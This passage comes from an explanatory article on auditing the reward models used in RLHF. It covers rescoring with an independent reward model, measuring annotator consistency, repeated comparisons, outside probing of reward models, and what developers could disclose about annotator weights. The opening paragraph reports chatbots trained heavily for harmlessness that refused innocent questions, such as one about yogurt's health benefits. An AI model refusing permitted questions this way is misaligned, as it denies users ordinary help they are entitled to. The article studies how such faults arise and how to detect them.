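An audit can also use a separate reward model, which costs less than collecting new votes. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) used one to rescore chatbots after training. Those trained with a heavy emphasis on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while the separate one penalised them. This case involved an error in a reward model rather than a changing interpretation, but rescoring could expose either.

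The second model has to be independent of the first. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run overrated the answers that the others scored highest, so the auditor should use a different base model. The auditor should also use different annotators, but even their votes can mislead if they share the old annotators' biases.

### Measure reliability outside the fit

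An auditor can check whether each person's answers are consistent even on contested questions, which have no known answers to test against. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose measuring consistency over time, across wordings and across orderings, as well as how strongly someone's answers correlate across related questions about the same value.

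A developer could score each annotator by the average or the lowest of the four measures, then multiply that annotator's share of the training loss by the score. An auditor could compare these scores with the learned weights. A low learned weight for a highly consistent annotator suggests that the learner is treating a stable view as noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried several of the measurements but not the weighting, and they leave open whether weighting would improve a reward model. In the PRISM data, they found 44 cases where the same person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the comparisons between reworded versions of a prompt, but this covers only three pairs of prompts.

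Removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. But the annotators never rated an identical prompt twice, so the analysis measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme could therefore look inconsistent. The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so giving their ratings more weight would make the reward stricter, whether or not it became more accurate.

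Repeating questions is a more direct test, but low agreement doesn't necessarily mean an annotator is unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Someone with an independent 80% chance of picking the better answer each time would be just as consistent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). People were less consistent when they had originally called an answer only slightly better, so an annotator who happens to get many close comparisons will look less reliable.

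Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items in between. This should expose annotators who click at random, but it can't rank the other annotators precisely. If someone gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval for their true consistency rate runs from about 58% to 92%.

The auditor should ask people the question again instead of asking them to confirm their recorded vote. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then justify their choices, but in 200 cases secretly showed them the answer they had rejected. The participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer.

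Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent annotator can still be consistently biased. They suggest also interviewing annotators about how they understand terms such as "helpful".

### What developers disclose

Most of these tests require access to the votes, annotator identifiers and training code. An outsider with only the finished reward model can probe its behaviour but can't refit it or inspect its weights.

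*Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models from the outside. It altered test items in ten ways, such as rewording answers without changing their meaning, and measured whether the models became less confident in the better answer. One InternLM model's confidence fell significantly under seven of the ten changes, while a larger Skywork model's showed no significant drop. These results are evidence that some reward models depend on surface wording, but an auditor can't use them to learn whose votes the developer discounted.

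No published audit of a deployed reward model appears to disclose annotator weights or noise parameters, though developers' own documentation may contain them. Many reward models have no learned weights to disclose because their developers used a plain Bradley–Terry model and treated every vote alike, which they could state in one sentence.

A developer whose system learns weights could publish the formula, the starting values, any priors, the distribution of weights, and the share of weights that reverse someone's votes. Averages by group would also help, and none of this requires naming individuals. If the reward model changes during training, the developer could also publish how the weights moved at each update. Outsiders could then see when the learner began to discount a group, but they would still need planted items or repeated questions to judge whether the discount was justified.
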